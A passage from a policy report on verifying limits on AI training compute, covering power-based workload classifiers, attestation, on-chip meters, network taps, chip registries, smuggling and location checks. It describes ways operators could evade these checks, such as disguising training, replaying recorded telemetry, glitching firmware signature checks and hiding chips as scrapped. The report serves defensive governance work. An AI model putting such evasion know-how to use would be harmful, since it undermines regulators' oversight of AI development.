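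The most effective disguise found could hide training in up to 73% of single windows, but the running total exposed 87% of the disguised runs within a day. Nearly all the rest would have escaped detection however long the test continued, because they hardly differed from permitted work in any window. In a small-scale experiment, this disguise nearly doubled the computation needed to reach the same model quality.

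These results come from simulated power data. In a real building, windows of permitted work might not vary independently. Kimpson and colleagues point out that prefill servers and large batches of automated tests may have a training-like rhythm, and that one NVIDIA card's power-management system produced a slow oscillation. A background job that ran for weeks could push the total steadily upwards. A regulator would have to set the alarm separately for each site, using periods when it was sure that nobody there was training.

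### Looking at the whole cluster

A large training run occupies many chips at once, so a regulator can judge them together. If a cluster has 2,600 chips and none is training, the classifier would wrongly flag about 80 of them, at an error rate of 3.06%. If all of them are training, it would flag about 2,570. If the regulator ignored any cluster with fewer than half its chips flagged, it would almost never be wrong, as long as errors on different chips were unrelated.

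But chips in a cluster usually work on the same job, so the classifier tends to make the same error on all of them. If all 2,600 are doing prefill for a popular chatbot, it may flag the entire cluster. Instead of collecting more of the same evidence, the regulator could check whether the chips exchange gradients, or whether the cluster's workload rises and falls with the number of customers online. Either check would be more useful.

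Much of this evidence is available only from inside the building. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that the distinctive traffic of a training cluster stays on its internal network. The same survey finds that a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, which does not distinguish it from other large electricity users. The rhythm that Kimpson and colleagues look for might distinguish it, but only if a meter on the building's supply takes at least two readings a second.

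Splitting a run among small sites weakens the cluster-level evidence, because each site has only a few chips and looks unremarkable. It should be much less effective against a classifier that examines individual chips. In the Covenant-72B run, each site trained normally for twenty minutes at a time between updates, and readings from its chips would probably have shown this. The case for chip-level readings is therefore strongest when training is scattered, which is also when a regulator is least likely to have the owner's readings.

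### Other ways to take the measurements

The electrical probe in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* clamps around a GPU's power cables. The researchers made 1,610 five-second recordings on one H200, covering 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. The classifier was 97% accurate on models that were not in its training data. When it was trained without examples of the hardest disguise, it detected that disguise 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the language model. The researchers then added a rule to detect the dip at the optimiser update, which raised the rate to at least 98%.

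The probe took ten million readings a second, but accuracy hardly changed when the researchers kept only one reading in 256. At four bytes each, the remaining readings would total about 13.5 gigabytes per chip per day, still thousands of times more than the nine counters produce.

*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a workshop paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tests whether software can recognise training after seeing only one family of models. Given power readings from the training of Llama models, the software recognised the training of Qwen models as similar. Inference looked clearly different, as did the training of ResNet-50, an image-recognition model. The training of BERT, an older kind of language model, fell near the boundary. A detector built around today's chatbots could therefore miss the training of a differently designed system. The experiment used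 a single GPU.

WAVE, the scheme mentioned earlier, makes finer distinctions. According to Rahman and Tajdari, it uses 24 specialised counters to sort inference into different families of work, with an accuracy of 87% to 93%. It slows chips by 1,200% to 5,300%, so nobody could run it continuously, but an inspector might use it for occasional spot checks.

### Checking work against a declaration

A regulator could ask the operator what it is running and check that the readings match, instead of looking for signs of training. Scher and Thiergart (2024) discussed this approach in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They thought that identifying a state's workloads from power use would probably be difficult, but more feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the operator's code.

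Kimpson's experiment tested the idea on one H200. The software learned the electrical patterns of three declared activities (prefill, decoding and sitting idle) and flagged anything that did not fit them. It had no examples of training, yet it flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained hidden training. In a day of continuous monitoring, it detected all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

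The false-alarm rate is uncertain because the chip was idle for all but half an hour of those 8.8 hours. There were no false alarms during the half-hour of decoding, but a test that short can't rule out a true rate of six an hour. If a million chips each raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive 2.7 million a day.

An alarm in this system means only that the work was undeclared. Scientific computing would set it off just as training would, so an inspector would have to ask the operator for an explanation. The method also depends on honest and complete initial recordings. If the operator secretly trains a model during them, the software may treat training as normal from then on and give no sign that anything is wrong. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and later test the monitor with real training.

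These conditions suit a large datacentre with a short list of regular jobs, such as the declared facilities in MIRI's treaty, but not a university laboratory or an office, where people run new programs every day. A regulator could hardly ask the owner of every small node to declare each program in advance and record it under supervision.

### How much training took place

Many of the rules depend on how much training takes place, as well as whether any does. When a site openly trains and does nothing else, the regulator can estimate the total with the European Commission's chip-based formula. The estimate is harder to make when the same chips also do permitted work, because power use gives little information about the number of operations.

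In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured the energy an NVIDIA A100 used per operation. It varied about 25-fold, depending mainly on the number format but also on the numbers themselves, so the same energy use can reflect very different amounts of computing. Even when the inspector could confirm the format of the declared work, an operator could hide operations equal to at least 41% of the chip's capacity. In the worst case the researchers could not rule out, the figure was 116%, which is possible because hidden work may use a faster format than declared work.

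Extra checks, combined with some assumptions about the kind of work an evader would hide, reduced the worst-case hidden capacity to 5.9%. One of the checks requires the inspector to know the chip's clock speed independently of the operator, and nobody has a practical way to do that yet. If 5.9% also held for a site with 10,000 H100s, the hidden capacity would equal 590 chips, which at full speed could reach 10^25 FLOP in about 200 days. The rhythm of training might still expose the operator, but the power meter alone would not show that the operator had stayed below the cap.

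### When the important work is inference

Reinforcement learning uses inference as part of training. A chip that only generates attempts at problems does no backward passes, so even a perfect classifier would label its work as inference. If a developer uses 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning, and four-fifths of this goes to generating attempts on separate machines, the classifier would identify only 2 × 10^24 FLOP as training. Synthetic data creates the same problem, because a model produces it through inference but the European Commission tells developers to include it in their training compute totals.

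A regulator could deal with this by tracing where the output goes, since the attempts must reach the chips that update the model. But text takes up little space, and a company that sells access to a chatbot sends out large amounts of it anyway.

Inference can also make a finished model more capable without further training. A company can have the model reason for longer or produce many answers and choose the best, or it can build the model into an agent that uses tools. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answered at once, but might take only 10^24 if it used much more computation per answer. The EU's threshold and the revoked American one do not cover this, because both count only training. In the earlier study of hardware controls, Ansari warned that training and inference might become harder to tell apart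 as their designs converge.

*Beyond Training* assesses twenty ways of governing inference, which it groups into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Fifteen rely on commercial technology that a major provider already uses. However, Ansari counts a method as ready if its underlying technology is in use, whether or not it is secure enough for regulation. The favourable ratings assume a cooperative company and users with limited skills. None of the twenty is adequate against a state that runs the models itself, and a person who can retrain a model can remove the safeguards inside it. The ratings also exclude models that people run on their own hardware, and that hardware would make up many of the nodes added by a universal scheme.

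If a moratorium bans large training runs but lets existing models operate, as MIRI's draft treaty would, companies could keep improving their models' results by using more computation on each answer, and a classifier would correctly classify this work as inference. Scher and Thiergart accept that agreements may eventually have to cover inference too. A limit on the total number of chips each company or country may operate would restrain both training and inference, and inspectors could enforce it without knowing which one a chip was running.

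## Making the readings hard to falsify

The classifiers described above need genuine readings, but on today's chips the readings come from the operator's software. An operator could program that software to return invented numbers, or could record a week of ordinary chatbot work and send the regulator that recording while the chips trained a model. The recorded readings would look exactly like inference, so *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* concludes that no improvement to the classifier could expose the trick.

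Rahman, who built the nine-counter classifier with Tajdari, acknowledges on the funding platform Manifund that an evader could exploit flaws in NVIDIA's software libraries or the operating system to insert readings that make training look like something else. More expensive chips do not solve this. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* notes that whoever controls the server can reset, forge or suppress the counters even on an H100, and that the chip keeps no sealed log to compare them with.

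### What a trustworthy reading needs

The usual remedy is attestation, in which hardware issues a cryptographically signed statement about its identity, software or activity. The chip signs with a secret key. Anyone who has the matching public key can then check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the message. Before a regulator can rely on a signed reading, five conditions have to hold:

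1. The chip holds a secret key that its owner cannot copy. Otherwise any computer could pose as the chip and send whatever readings the owner liked.
2. The chip checks its own firmware (its built-in, low-level software) at start-up and refuses to run any that lacks the manufacturer's signature. Otherwise the owner could install firmware that signs false readings with the real key.
3. Each reading includes the time, from a clock the owner cannot adjust, and a random number that the regulator has just sent. Otherwise the owner could send March's readings again in June.
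4. The casing shows whether anybody has opened it. Otherwise the owner could extract the key, or feed a false signal into a sensor so that the chip signed a wrong number.
5. The regulator investigates when a chip falls silent. Otherwise the owner could simply disconnect the meter.

A signature proves which device sent a reading, but not that the reading is right. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) therefore points out that much depends on whether the measurement takes place inside the protected casing.

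They also describe a common attack on the start-up check. The attacker replaces the firmware, then briefly disturbs the chip's voltage just as the chip checks the signature, so that the check wrongly succeeds. Repeating the check several times can protect against this. Petrie and Aarne suggest dealing with silence by having every chip frequently send an "all OK" signal. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which an attempt to open the casing wipes the signing key, so the chip can no longer send a valid signal.

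Current datacentre GPUs have parts of this chain. According to Ansari, NVIDIA fuses a key into each H100 during manufacture, and the chip can check its firmware and issue signed attestations. NVIDIA designed these features to protect the data of cloud customers who share machines, and they are not meant to resist advanced physical attacks. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* cites researchers who broke this protection cheaply. In April, Ansari found that the protection did not yet work for jobs that use several GPUs, which include all large training runs.

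Even perfect attestation can show that a particular job used particular software, but not that the chip did nothing else that week, because the owner could run a second job without requesting an attestation. To rule this out, the regulator needs a meter to record everything the chip does.

### Three designs for a meter on the chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across each new chip. Each block controls some minor but essential function, such as a switch that routes data, and stores a "usage allowance" that starts at zero when the chip powers on. To raise the allowance, the block generates a random number, the owner passes it to the regulator, and the regulator returns a signed licence that is valid only for that number. Every operation reduces the allowance by one. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops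 working and the chip's calculations go wrong. The regulator can add up the licences it has issued to get an upper limit on the chip's work.

Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of its transistors. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them, and repeat this on each chip. Issuing the licences would be automatic, but with 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips and two licences per block per day, the regulator's computers would have to sign about 23,000 licences a second. The regulator's signing key would be an obvious target, because a thief could use it to issue unlimited licences. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to sign each licence.

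Ansari is less confident about the blocks, which are spread across the surface of the chip with no protective casing. Forty thousand transistors may also be too few once designers add defences against voltage attacks and spies who infer secrets from power use.

The second design, FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), seals the AI chip and a separate "guarantee processor" in one enclosure. The guarantee processor monitors the AI chip's work and signs a certificate if the work complies with a rule, without revealing the model or the data. Because this processor is small and simple, its makers could publish the design for rival governments to inspect. Unlike the other two designs, FlexHEG could also add up all the operations that went into one model, because guarantee processors on different chips could exchange signed records.

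In the strongest version, everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which also encrypts it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting an H100's traffic with the wider network would take computing power equal to about 0.5% of the chip's own, and encrypting the much faster links between neighbouring chips would take about 3%.

They do not give a price for the whole system, but guess that developers would tolerate an extra cost of 1–2% ordinarily and 5% if regulations required it. The enclosure is the hardest part to build. A single B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through a casing that keeps tools out. A casing that technicians regularly open for repairs is also less secure. Petrie and Aarne think that a national government could probably break into the best enclosures available today. *International Security Applications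 of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that physical defences are much harder to verify than software or processor logic, so countries that distrust each other may need to design the casing together.

The third design adapts counters that chips already have, such as the H100's counts of operations and data transfers. A manufacturer could add a maximum value that depends on a licence. Ansari considers this the cheapest approach and the weakest against a dishonest owner, because engineers built these counters for debugging and anyone can access them through the firmware.

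| Design | Cost | Maturity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded blocks | About 0.5% of the chip's area | Design on paper | No casing protects the blocks |
| FlexHEG | No firm estimate; target of 1–2% extra, or 5% under regulation | Design, plus a prototype that measures power | Breaking one enclosure defeats the meter |
| Adapted counters | Lowest of the three | Counters exist, but secure reporting does not | The owner can reach the counters through firmware |

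Ansari would use adapted counters for domestic rules, where companies cooperate, and sealed guarantee processors for treaties. A national moratorium is a domestic rule, but the companies it restrains may have strong reasons to cheat, so adapted counters would probably not be enough against the most determined of them.

### Checks that do not rely on the chip

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* explores what a regulator could learn if it trusted neither the chip nor the server. The regulator sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer. A chip that is already busy will answer late. The researchers tried four kinds of puzzle:

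- a search for a number whose hash (a short digital fingerprint) falls below a target, which uses many processor cores and a lot of memory
- a long chain of calculations that the chip can only do in order
- a large matrix multiplication, the kind of arithmetic that dominates AI work
- a memory test, in which the regulator fills part of the chip's memory with random data and later asks for a hash that depends on it

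An otherwise idle H100 solved the matrix puzzle in 2.3 seconds on average. The average rose to 3.0 seconds when the chip was also running a 1.1-billion-parameter language model, and to 4.7 seconds with a 72-billion-parameter model. For the memory test, the researchers loaded 60 gigabytes of random data onto an H100 with 96 gigabytes of memory. If the data had moved to the server's ordinary memory, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer, a delay easily detected over the internet.

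The first three puzzles use a lot of power and slow the chip's other work if the regulator runs them continuously. The memory test uses almost no extra power because it runs only at random moments, but the regulator's data always occupies nearly two-thirds of the chip's memory, leaving 36 gigabytes free. Of the three models that the researchers ran alongside this test, only the largest needed enough memory to push the data out.

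These tests can detect only that a chip is busy, and the competing jobs in the experiments were all inference. The tests would therefore work better on a chip that its owner had promised to leave idle than on one with permitted work to do. The researchers did not set a threshold for an alarm or measure error rates, and they describe the results as indicators, not proof. They accept that an owner could pass the puzzle to another GPU of the same model. To prevent an owner from using one idle chip to solve the puzzles for several busy ones, a regulator would have to test every chip at a site at the same moment.

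The auditor's electrical probe gives more information about the kind of work, but according to *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, the regulator would probably need a continuous presence on site. The probe's readings also need protection on their way to the regulator. The probe is easier to secure than a GPU because it is much simpler and the regulator can choose who makes it.

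Kimpson found that an operator gains nothing by leaving a permitted activity out of the initial recordings that teach the monitor what is normal. When the recordings omitted idle time, the monitor raised an alarm during 99.97% of idle time. The evidence on power use does not yet reflect field conditions, however. To calculate how much work a power meter could miss, Kimpson and colleagues used readings from the A100's own energy counter, which nobody was trying to falsify. They left tests with external meters for later.

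Several kinds of sensor would be harder to fool than one, because an operator would have to make all the false readings agree. Rahman's new project will add a thermal camera, microphones and magnetic sensors to a group of six GPUs. The sensors and the equipment to mount and read them cost about $1,900.

Network taps, which copy the data passing along a cable, give a regulator more detail than power readings. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, describes how they could work without showing a company's secrets to the regulator:

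1. The operator declares what its chips are doing.
2. A tap hashes each message, adds the time and a signature, and sends only this record and the message's address details to a log that the regulator trusts.
3. The operator keeps the messages themselves.
4. Later, the regulator picks some entries and asks for the matching messages. If the operator has changed even one character, the hash will not match.
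5. A secure facility checks whether the messages fit the declared work.

Taps on the cables that connect a datacentre to the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the datacentre. Taps on the much busier cables inside would cost an estimated 0.2–1.5%. For a $1 billion datacentre, that is under $100,000 for the outer taps and $2–15 million for the inner ones. Stock exchanges already use similar equipment, and an operator could add taps to an existing datacentre.

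Most of the cables between racks are optical, and a simple splitter can divert some of the light to the tap. Inside a rack, many of the links are copper. Tapping those would require help from the companies that make the switches or signal repeaters, and it would take at least a year before manufacturing could begin. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also expects taps on the links of individual chips to be very difficult. An inner tap between racks would therefore miss a training run that stayed within one rack. On a rack of 72 B200s, equivalent to about 160 H100s, such a run could reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's treaty in about six months.

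The outer taps can still be useful in that case, because a hidden model is of little value until it leaves the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that records a hash of everything entering or leaving a cluster. It also removes subtler signals, such as messages an operator could hide in the timing of data or in unused parts of an address label. The device contains no processor that both sides have to trust. A prototype should cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. The device would not stop anyone from carrying a model out on a disk, so inspectors would also need to watch the doors.

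Outer taps would be particularly useful against distributed training, because the sites have to exchange updates. If each of 34 small sites had a tap, the regulator could ask for the contents of the regular messages between them. But an evader is unlikely to invite an inspector to install one, and taps, like every external check, work only at sites the regulator knows about.

### Tamper-evident or tamper-proof

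A tamper-evident casing reveals that somebody has broken in, while a tamper-responsive one also reacts by erasing the key or destroying the chip. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim for tamper evidence, as nuclear inspectors do, because absolute protection is unrealistic.

How hard the readings are to falsify depends on who is attacking. A company that wants to avoid a reporting rule will mostly attack software, and existing security features could stop much of this if manufacturers applied them properly. A wealthy criminal group might use voltage attacks on selected chips. A government laboratory can cut open a chip and rewire it, but doing this to thousands of chips one at a time would be extremely expensive. Ansari considers factory sabotage the more serious threat from governments, because one hidden flaw in a design could affect every chip made from it. Petrie recommends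 that auditors take apart a random sample of finished chips to look for such flaws.

Tamper evidence deters only those who fear being caught. A government that has decided to leave a treaty can break the seals openly, so Petrie and Aarne think any promise about how chips will be used in future needs a casing that can disable them. A broken seal is also useful only if an inspector sees it before the prohibited run ends. A visit every six months would be enough for a site with sixteen H100s, but a cluster of 100,000 could pass the treaty's limit within hours, so it would need resident inspectors, live cameras or chips that shut themselves down.

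Such cameras are already common in datacentres. Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals turned out to be breakable, but think an operator could hardly break the seals on a large share of a datacentre's chips without anyone noticing. Ordinary seals, cameras and unannounced visits may therefore together be adequate for large sites well before anyone builds a perfect enclosure.

### When the hardware could be ready

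Ansari's review from April rates twenty hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale. The table gives some of the results.

| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Billing records, power monitoring, physical inspection, and workload classification where the operator cooperates |
| Near-term | Customer identity checks, chip registries, and attestation with existing commercial features |
| Needs research and development | On-chip metering, FlexHEG, attestation that resists a hostile government, and off-switches |
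| Speculative | Training runs that several parties must jointly authorise with digital signatures |

The ratings are one researcher's judgement from published work, and Ansari acknowledges that chip companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret. Still, nearly everything that works today depends on an honest operator or a human inspector, while the tools for monitoring a dishonest operator from a distance are still being researched. Nobody had yet manufactured Petrie's blocks or the full FlexHEG design, or tested either against physical attacks.

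Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and another four years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use. That totals five and a half to eight years, so if the companies had started in April 2026, the system would be ready between late 2031 and spring 2034. Petrie and Aarne's own rough estimate is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer begins serious work.

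A government can impose a meter on all the world's chips only while a few companies make nearly all of them. Ansari estimates that this concentration might weaken by about 2032 in a pessimistic case or 2036 in an optimistic one. These dates are guesses, but if the earlier one is right, a programme that started now might finish just as the concentration weakened.

### Chips already sold

New designs don't change the millions of chips that people already own. Petrie and Aarne's timeline assumes that old chips stop mattering once faster ones make them uncompetitive for frontier development, which takes 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new generation comes out. But old chips still work, and a distributed run of 10^25 FLOP may need only a few hundred of them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* lists large stockpiles of older chips as one way to get around the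 system.

A moratorium could make this problem worse. Petrie and Aarne point out that old chips would take longer to become irrelevant if growth in new ones slowed. A halt on building datacentres would slow that growth. The Senate bill might go further if its ban on "upgrading" covers replacing old chips. A government that wants both a construction halt and universal metering would need to let owners exchange unmetered chips for metered ones.

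Updating firmware is the fastest way to change existing hardware. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) estimates that within a year some current chips could support offline licensing, one of the locks in the Pause Button proposal. Petrie adds that the H100 appears to have the necessary security features. The manufacturer would have to write and sign the new firmware, and owners would have to install it. Honest companies would probably comply, but an evader could keep a chip offline and keep using the old firmware.

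Owners could also add new parts. A guarantee processor on a plug-in card could read an AI chip's memory directly, although a skilled operator might falsify the data on its way to the card. A replacement network card would be harder to bypass, because all the traffic between that server and the rest of the cluster passes through it. But large cloud companies have built their systems around custom network cards that would be expensive to replace. Petrie and Aarne suggest treating an entire datacentre as the sealed enclosure, which avoids modifying the chips.

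Each of these methods can bring a known chip under supervision, so together they could cover most of the world's large datacentres within a few years. They don't work on chips in an undeclared office, where the regulator has to depend on sales records, searches and informants.

### An open observatory on public clusters

Some of the groundwork could begin before the secure hardware exists. Under one proposal, publicly funded computing centres would set up an open observatory for compute verification and publish readings from their own AI jobs, labelled with what each job was. Anyone could use this archive to build classifiers or try to fool them. The centres could later add power probes, network taps and attestation, and compare the results on jobs they already understood.

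Switzerland would be a natural place to start. Its Alps supercomputer has more than 10,000 NVIDIA GH200 chips, which Swiss researchers have used to train an open model called Apertus. Frontier companies, which also have machines of this size, will probably not publish labelled readings. Independent researchers can label their jobs but rarely have access to more than a few chips. Readings from thousands of chips working together would fill a gap in Rahman and Tajdari's tests.

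The proposal is inspired by Galmon, a volunteer project to monitor Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system. Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019, and its operators said very little about the cause. Within roughly two months, volunteers had built a network of receivers that tracked the satellites independently and published any faults.

The observatory's proposer admits that the comparison is imperfect. Galileo's satellites broadcast to everyone, whereas a datacentre has to choose to share its readings, and nobody was trying to deceive the Galmon volunteers. A voluntary scheme would mostly attract organisations that nobody is worried about, and an AI company might join so it could argue against compulsory checks.

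The last objection is the most serious, because a company could point to its published readings while training something else on other chips. Confining the scheme to public research centres at first would reduce that risk. The observatory could show which falsifications other sensors catch, and how often those sensors raise false alarms on a cluster of realistic size, though it would not make anyone's readings harder to falsify.

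## Finding and counting every chip

A regulator can meter, seal or tap only the chips it knows about, and an owner who never declares a chip doesn't need to falsify its readings. Monitoring every node therefore requires a complete list of who holds each AI chip and where. The United States has no such list. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers that export officials have no reliable way to know where chips end up after the initial export (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*).

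### How many chips exist

Epoch AI estimated the world's stock of AI chips at 15.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* covers chips from NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Together, these chips need more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

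That total is already well out of date. Epoch AI also found that capacity has doubled about every seven months since 2022, with a likely range of six to eight months, as *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) reports. If the trend has held for the eleven months since, the stock is now:

15.7 million × 2^(11/7) ≈ 47 million H100-equivalents

The six-to-eight-month range gives between 41 and 56 million. At this rate, officials who spent seven months compiling a register would then have to add as much new capacity as existed when they began.

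These are estimates of computing capacity, but a register has to list individual chips. One B200 counts as about 2.25 H100s, while an older A100 counts as about a third of one. Epoch AI estimates the number of NVIDIA chips from the company's revenue. NVIDIA does not consistently publish sales for each type of chip, so Epoch AI uses comments from earnings reports to divide the revenue among chip types, then applies estimated prices. If a company earns $10 billion from a chip that Epoch AI thinks costs $40,000, the estimate is 250,000 chips. If the true price is 10% lower, there are nearly 28,000 more, enough for ten training runs of 10^25 FLOP each in ninety days. Revenue figures are precise enough to track the industry's growth but not to detect a few thousand hidden chips.

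### Who owns them

Some AI chips are easy to trace because their makers keep them. Until this year Google was the only direct customer for its own chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, and Amazon mostly installs its chips in its own datacentres. Voronoi's *Ranked* puts shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100-equivalents for NVIDIA, 976,000 for Google, 226,000 for AMD, 221,000 for Amazon and 132,000 for Huawei. So about a quarter of the new capacity in those three months went to Google and Amazon more or less directly, without passing through a reseller.

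NVIDIA's chips, about two-thirds of the total, have many more buyers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates the holdings of the largest American cloud companies, Elon Musk's xAI, and Chinese customers. The holdings of smaller cloud companies, universities, foreign governments and ordinary businesses are much harder to estimate, because few of them publish what they buy. Even a small share matters a great deal, because 1% of the stock at the end of 2025 would be 157,000 H100-equivalents.

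Knowing who owns a chip is also not enough to know who is using it. *AI Chip Owners*, from Epoch AI, reports that most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on, so in September Epoch AI launched separate estimates of the compute that five leading developers use. A regulator enforcing a limit on training would have to know about both the owner and any large tenant.

### Older chips and gaming cards

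NVIDIA's customers spent about $152 billion on its datacentre computing products in the three financial years to January 2025. According to Epoch AI, Blackwell chips reached large volumes only after that, so most of the money bought Hopper chips such as the H100, or the older A100. These older generations are now a small part of NVIDIA's sales, but owners have not discarded them. They are also the chips being resold, and many of the first buyers never had to tell anyone where the chips were going.

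Epoch AI's figures for NVIDIA start from its datacentre revenue, so they leave out gaming cards. A high-end gaming card has 24 or 32 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 on a standard H100, and lacks a fast link for joining thousands of cards together. Shops sell these cards to anyone, and buyers resell them online without giving a name. A register that included them would have to cover a large part of the world's gamers, film editors and engineers, to monitor hardware badly suited to large training runs. Even the MIRI treaty in effect exempts nearly all of these people, because it takes many gaming cards to equal sixteen H100s.

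### A register from factory to scrapyard

A chip registry is an official record of who holds each AI chip and where. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed something close to one (CNAS 2025). Companies would have to notify the US government whenever they exported a controlled AI chip, re-exported it or transferred its ownership. To cover a chip's whole life, a registry would need an entry at each of the following stages.

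| Stage | What the registry records | How officials can lose track |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | The chip's identity number and type | A factory reports a working chip as defective, or belongs to a country outside the scheme |
| Assembly | Which chips are in which server | Somebody relabels the server or swaps its parts |
| Sale | Each distributor, reseller and buyer | The buyer is a shell company |
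| Delivery | The site where the chip will run | The chip goes to a warehouse and then somewhere else |
| Use | The operator and any large tenant | The tenant uses a false name, or is in another country |
| Repair and resale | The replacement chip, or the new owner | The owner sells privately and reports nothing |
| Scrapping | Proof that the chip no longer works | The owner reports a working chip as destroyed |

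Chips are easiest to track in the early stages, because few factories make advanced ones. Tracking sales is harder. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that chip designers often do not sell to the final user. A chip may first pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, and each transaction is an opportunity to divert it. In one case that AI Frontiers describes, more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia within six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

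The law could make each registered owner responsible for a chip until the next owner accepts it in the register, much as some countries do with cars. This would give owners a strong reason to report sales, but it would not help when the last registered owner is a shell company that has closed.

Scrapping gets little attention, but as chips age, owners would be tempted to hide some by falsely reporting them as scrapped. Suppose owners report 500,000 chips as scrapped in a year but 1% of them survive. If those 5,000 chips are H100s and end up with one developer, it could use them to perform 10^25 FLOP in about 47 days. Inspectors would need to see the chips destroyed, or at least collect the parts that hold their identity keys.

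### How complete the register has to be

No register of millions of chips is perfect, and how many can be missing before a moratorium fails depends almost entirely on the training limit. This table takes the stock at the end of 2025 and assumes, as a worst case, that one developer gathers all the missing chips into ordinary clusters. The last three columns give the number of ninety-day runs the developer could do at once.

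| Share of stock missing | H100-equivalents missing | Runs of 10^24 FLOP | Runs of 10^25 FLOP | Runs of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 157,000 | 600 | 60 | 6 |
| 0.1% | 15,700 | 60 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 1,570 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

In practice the missing chips would belong to many people, most of whom had forgotten to file a form. A developer who wanted 26,000 of them for a run of 10^26 FLOP would have to find those people and buy from them in secret. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs only 260 H100s, about one in every 60,000 in the stock, and a single careless university or bankrupt start-up could supply that many. A registry with some gaps could therefore support a limit of 10^26 FLOP, but it could not by itself support the 10^24 limit in MIRI's treaty.

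### Smuggled chips

Smuggling gives a rough idea of how many chips go missing today. The United States has restricted exports of its best AI chips to China since 2022. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If each were equal to one H100, they would make up nearly 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, enough for about 170 simultaneous ninety-day runs of 10^25 FLOP each.

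The estimate is very uncertain because researchers have to estimate how much smuggling nobody has detected. Indictments and press investigations have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, and the number of chips in those schemes is the minimum. The true total is twice that number if half of the smuggling is hidden, and ten times if 90% is. In an early simulation, CNAS (2023) estimated that a concerted effort could bring in from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of chips. The recent estimate is near the top of that range.

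Few people now dispute that chips are smuggled on a large scale. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December that smugglers were taking computers with the company's chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In *Covert Compute*, a report for the research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace the smuggling routes, which include purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Kondi also examined the ownership of one company, already under American scrutiny, that had imported $4.6 billion worth of chips.

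The 450,000 figure is for chips that American officials may have lost track of. A large share are probably in ordinary Chinese datacentres, where the Chinese government could find them if it wanted to. Chinese officials would have to declare those chips under a treaty that China had joined, but an American moratorium without China would leave them outside American jurisdiction, even if the regulator knew where each one was.

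### Checking location by timing a reply

A registry records where a chip is supposed to be. Location verification tests whether it is really there. Satellite positioning is the obvious method, but satellite signals are weak inside a datacentre, and an owner can fake them. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, favours timing messages over the internet, which is less precise but much harder to cheat. A check has four steps:

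1. A "landmark" server at a known address sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it immediately.
3. The server checks the signature and measures the time between question and answer.
4. The regulator converts that time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres per second. If the round trip takes t seconds, the greatest possible distance is:

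d = 200,000 × t ÷ 2

A round trip of one millisecond therefore puts the chip within 100 kilometres of the server. Suppose the server is in Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a chip there could not answer in less than 26 milliseconds. An owner can slow a reply down but cannot make the signal travel faster, and so cannot make the chip seem closer than it is. (Radio signals in air travel half as fast again as light in fibre, so a cautious regulator would allow 150 kilometres per millisecond.)

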